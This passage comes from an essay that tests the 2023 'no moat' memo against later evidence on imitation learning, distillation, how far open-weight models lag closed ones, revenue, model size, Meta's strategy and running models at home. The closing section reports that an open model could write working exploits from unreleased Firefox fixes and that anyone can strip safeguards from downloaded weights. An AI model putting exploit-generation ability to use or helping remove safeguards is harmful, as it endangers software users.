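The models did much worse on benchmarks. Training on the broad mix of conversations brought no improvement on HumanEval, on exam questions from many subjects, or on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Some scores fell, including the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, which dropped from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. The researchers thought that part of the decline came from a mismatch between conversational training and the format of the tests. Scores did rise steadily with the size of the base model.

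The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model did the same 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt again, it used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the model with the most imitation data, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

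Crowd workers without specialist knowledge or much time can easily miss such errors, which is probably the main reason their ratings conflicted with the benchmarks. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the workers', so using an AI judge did not solve the problem. The study casts doubt on the Vicuna and Koala results that Sernau relied on, because in both tests, answers scored well if they looked good to the judge.

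Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark from 20% to 27%, which closed more than half of the gap with ChatGPT.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues added two tests in a peer-reviewed version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). Broad imitation did not help with school mathematics problems, but it somewhat improved summaries of news articles. In the revised abstract, they also describe imitation more favorably, writing that it can teach a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic answers. Those abilities may be most of what someone needs for help drafting an email. Producing them for a few hundred dollars was an achievement, and Sernau was right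 to take it seriously.

The researchers nevertheless reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Sernau's about moats. They argued that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model, while a company that only fine-tunes someone else's base model on private data is easier to copy. They agreed with Sernau that fine-tuning offers little protection, but they did not think this put Google or OpenAI in much danger.

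### Later evidence on imitation

The 2023 study tested fairly simple methods, and Gudibande and colleagues said that better data collection, or using the stronger model in RLHF, might change the results. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek provided a counterexample by fine-tuning several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples generated with the help of its R1 model. Most of the examples were step-by-step solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. One resulting model, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions, the model solved 47%.

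Imitation can therefore transfer problem-solving ability, and the broad conclusion of 2023 no longer holds. The narrower findings fit DeepSeek's results fairly well. Its examples concentrated on particular skills, like the 6,000 factual questions that had worked in 2023, and they included the reasoning as well as the answer. The base model still mattered, since the same method reached 28.9% with a model of only 1.5 billion weights. DeepSeek also started from models much stronger than the original LLaMA.

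This evidence supports the suggestion in Sernau's memo that Google invest in "more aggressive forms of distillation", meaning methods for passing one model's abilities on to another. It doesn't support his claims about the chatbots of spring 2023, whose developers had mostly copied ordinary conversations. Distillation also requires that somebody first build the stronger model, and Gudibande and colleagues expected that model's abilities to set a rough upper limit on what an imitator could learn.

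## Did open models go on to overtake Google and OpenAI?

Open models did not overtake Google and OpenAI. From 2023 to autumn 2026, the best open-weight models usually stayed a few months behind the best closed ones, and by 2026 customers were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on closed models. The open-weight models that came closest were enormous ones pretrained by companies, most of them Chinese, and were not the kind Sernau had in mind.

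Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, rejected the forecast in July 2023. Roth reports in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real* that Hassabis believed the memo was genuine and disagreed with its conclusions, though he hadn't read it in detail. He expected Google's researchers to keep producing the main breakthroughs, as they had in the past. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose work had gone into several open-weight projects, took a middle position the day after the leak, arguing that the big companies' technical moats were eroding but their advantages in business and resources were not.

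Google did lose ground, but to other companies with closed models. When Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The lag behind closed models

Sernau predicted that open source would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless the company changed its stance. He gave no date, so the forecast can't strictly be proven wrong, but researchers have measured whether the gap is closing. They usually express the gap as the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match.

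The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The best open-weight model trailed the world's best model by an average of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

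The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. The researchers redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. When they required its best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier analysis by the same organization found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap has not steadily narrowed since the memo.

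Other tests mostly give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It later tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further results from autumn 2026, one for hacking and one for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

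| Test | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Index of many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| US government, overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| US government, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK government, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
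| Independent index, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Open-weight models probably look better on public benchmarks than they really are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open-weight models may be training harder for the public tests. Companies with closed models also don't release everything they have, so their lead may be larger than a comparison of released models shows.

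The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and it came four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calculated that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. It supported Sernau's forecast more than any earlier release had. But the gap soon widened again, and SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published the memo, later concluded that hardly anyone had used R1 for valuable work.

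*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable account of the trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed models in each. In the first era, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in mid-2023 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and no open-weight model closed that gap until July 2024. In the second, matching o1-preview took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming on their own, matching Anthropic's Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months and matching GPT-5.2 took 6. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time halves with each era.

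Three eras are too few to establish much of a trend, and the method measures how long it takes to catch up with a fixed target, while the leaders keep releasing new models. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first, so a developer who is six months behind today is three or four releases behind. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index when Anthropic's new Fable 5 scored 60.

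Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, was the strongest candidate for an open model that had caught up. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building website and app interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and more likely six, because Moonshot had run the benchmarks at maximum effort and the results probably overstated the model's practical value. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 could outscore it on their own set of tests.

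### Whether people would pay

Sernau also wrote that people "will not pay for a restricted model" when free ones are comparable in quality. The clearest evidence against the business warning he drew from this is the income of Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that by August 2026 the company was earning more than $65 billion a year. It had added nearly all of that annual rate since the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025.

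Open-weight models have also found a large market. In August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. The OpenAI figure is five months older and excludes ChatGPT, and cheaper tokens bring in less money, so the comparison doesn't show that open-weight models earn more. Still, businesses use them on a larger scale than anyone could have claimed for Vicuna or Koala.

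Open models are cheaper than closed ones, but rarely free. Anyone can download the weights of a giant model, but few people own the machines to run it, so most users pay a company such as Fireworks to do so. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading closed models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A business choosing between open and closed models weighs a lower price against quality, whereas Sernau described a choice between free and paid models.

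At the frontier, open-weight models met Sernau's condition, "comparable in quality", only briefly and on some tests. By a looser standard, matching what people were happy to pay for a few months earlier, they met it in April 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in SemiAnalysis's tests. Anthropic's customers did not leave in large numbers for a cheaper equivalent of its older model. Presumably many wanted the newer one, since a better coding agent can do work that the previous version could not. Sernau seems to have thought that people would stop caring about quality beyond a certain level, but models had not reached that level, at least for programming.

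The software around a model matters as well. Cloutier and colleagues said they preferred Fable partly because of products such as Claude Code, which give the model tools and manage its work. A company can protect that kind of advantage even while others copy its model's abilities. Cheaper rivals could still reduce closed companies' profit margins, but Cloutier and colleagues thought this danger was less serious than many investors feared.

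### Cheap fine-tunes or giant models

Sernau predicted that large models would not be more capable "in the long run" if people could improve small ones faster. He urged Google to take models with fewer than 20 billion weights seriously. The leading open-weight models instead grew far larger. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights and that of DeepSeek's biggest model as 1.6 trillion. That would make Kimi K3 about 215 times the size of the larger Vicuna.

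The cost of pretraining grew too. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, with its trillion tokens, needed about

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. Epoch AI estimates $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 124 times as many. Nobody does that in an evening on a laptop. Nor did small, carefully chosen datasets replace large ones, as Sernau had hoped. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active weight in open-weight models had been growing about threefold every year. Recent ones used 20 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

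He was right that size isn't everything. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth as much computing to train as GPT-4, and it scored 146 on the index, compared with GPT-4's 126. Better methods account for much of the progress, and other developers can copy them. But closed companies can use the same methods with more processors. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing as DeepSeek-V3.2.

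The best recent support for Sernau's idea of building on an existing model instead of retraining from scratch is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had kept the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining. GLM-5.3 became the strongest open-weight model at hacking tasks. Sernau expected such improvements to come from many outsiders, each adding a LoRA update to the last, but here they came from a single company working on a powerful base model that it had paid to pretrain.

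Small models have also improved. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the world's best models within a year. A later example is Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. In February 2026 it scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 142 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship exactly a year earlier, though the margins of error overlap. But the best models had improved too, and within two weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which scored 156.

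### Meta, the "one clear winner"

Sernau thought Meta had gained the most from the leak, because outsiders were improving its model design for free and it could use their work in its own products. Meta acted as if it agreed for about two years. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most commercial use, removing the obstacle that had frustrated GPT4All's users. A year later Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, became the first open-weight model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo in SemiAnalysis's tests.

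The advantage did not last. Cloutier and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick (2025) as a disappointment that ended the excitement over R1. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had received "a middling reaction". Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Meta got close to the frontier by starting again, so the public's work on Llama was worth much less to it than Sernau had predicted. Willison had warned in 2023 that a new base model would have this effect.

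Meta then partly reversed course. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models for laptops, along with a 6,500-word essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks".

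Those weights arrived on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 in the meantime, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would open that version. Three days before the open release, *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced Meta's most capable models, which Meta offers through its own paid service for developers. Meta's current policy seems to be to sell its newest models and publish slightly older ones. The licence for Muse Spark Open lets "many developers" use it free, which implies that some must pay. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims a lead only among American models, and the strongest open-weight models in the tests above all came from China.

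### Google and OpenAI publish small models

Google followed Sernau's advice to publish small models, though there is no evidence that the memo was the reason. All of its Gemma models have been open-weight. Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, scored 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, well above the 113 scored by the largest version of Llama 2, which has nearly eight times as many weights. Gemma 2 9B also came within about two points of the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had offered a year earlier. Gemma 4, whose larger version has 31 billion weights, followed in April 2026.

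Sernau thought Google should lead the open community and accept some loss of control over its models, as it had with its Android phone software. Google released the open-weight Gemma models but kept its strongest models, the Gemini series, closed. Gemma gives developers a reason to work with Google's technology without offering them a substitute for its best product.

OpenAI made a similar compromise. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with an unrestrictive licence, and two days later it released GPT-5 as a closed model. They scored 141 and 150 respectively on the same index. Sernau predicted that open models would eclipse OpenAI "unless they change their stance". OpenAI's position in 2026 depends on the models it has kept closed, so it is a weak defence of the memo to say that releasing gpt-oss-120b was such a change.

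### Running models at home

The forecast that people would run capable models on their own machines has proved more accurate. Gerganov's llama.cpp has become a standard tool for this. His team joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2026. Meta listed llama.cpp among the programs that could run Muse Spark Open from the day of its release.

That model shows how far home computing has come and how much hardware the best models need. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta recommends running it on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 1.6 terabytes, so it must be quantized to fewer than about 10 bits to fit in the pair's combined terabyte. At 8 bits, the computers have to read 42 gigabytes of weights for every token. Each can read 1.2 terabytes a second, which limits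 them to roughly 29 tokens a second if they take turns. In 2023, Gerganov's MacBook ran a model less than a hundredth of the size at 18 tokens a second.

Meta had the model fix bugs and add features to a real iPhone app, and edit video, entirely on the two Macs. Meta chose these demonstrations, so they don't establish how often such an agent fails. Two top-end workstations are also much more powerful than Sernau's "beefy laptop".

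Models that fit on a laptop are useful for programming but need close supervision. One developer, commenting on *How far behind are open models?*, had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 and sometimes chose the smaller model. It automated much of the boring work, and because it "forces tight supervision", the developer kept understanding the code. That is a sensible reason for an experienced programmer to use a local model, but the need for supervision is also the main limit on local coding agents, since much of the money in this market comes from people who want to hand over a long task and leave it.

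### Secrets and control

The memo holds up best if its title is read narrowly, to mean that neither Google nor OpenAI could protect its lead by keeping its methods secret. Sernau argued that researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them and that outsiders rediscover the rest. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it. Three years later Patel co-wrote *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier et al.), which states that "nothing stays secret forever" and describes a cycle much like the one Sernau expected, in which a closed company makes an advance, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes.

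On this reading, a technical lead is worth some months of sales, and then the company has to earn it again. OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved as if they were worried. Ars Technica reported that they had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation of their models. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

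Distillation supports Sernau's view that secrecy fails, but it undercuts his prediction that open models would overtake closed ones, because a developer who depends on copying the leader will struggle to pass it. A company that can afford to renew its lead every few months has a lasting advantage even if none of its inventions stay secret. That advantage comes from money, processors and customers, which Hazy Research had expected to keep mattering.

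Sernau was also largely right that free models undermine the restrictions on closed ones. In spring 2023 the free models were too weak for this to matter much. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. Restrictions on closed models can still give defenders time to repair their software, since the most dangerous abilities appear in those models first. AISI found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, and that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind.
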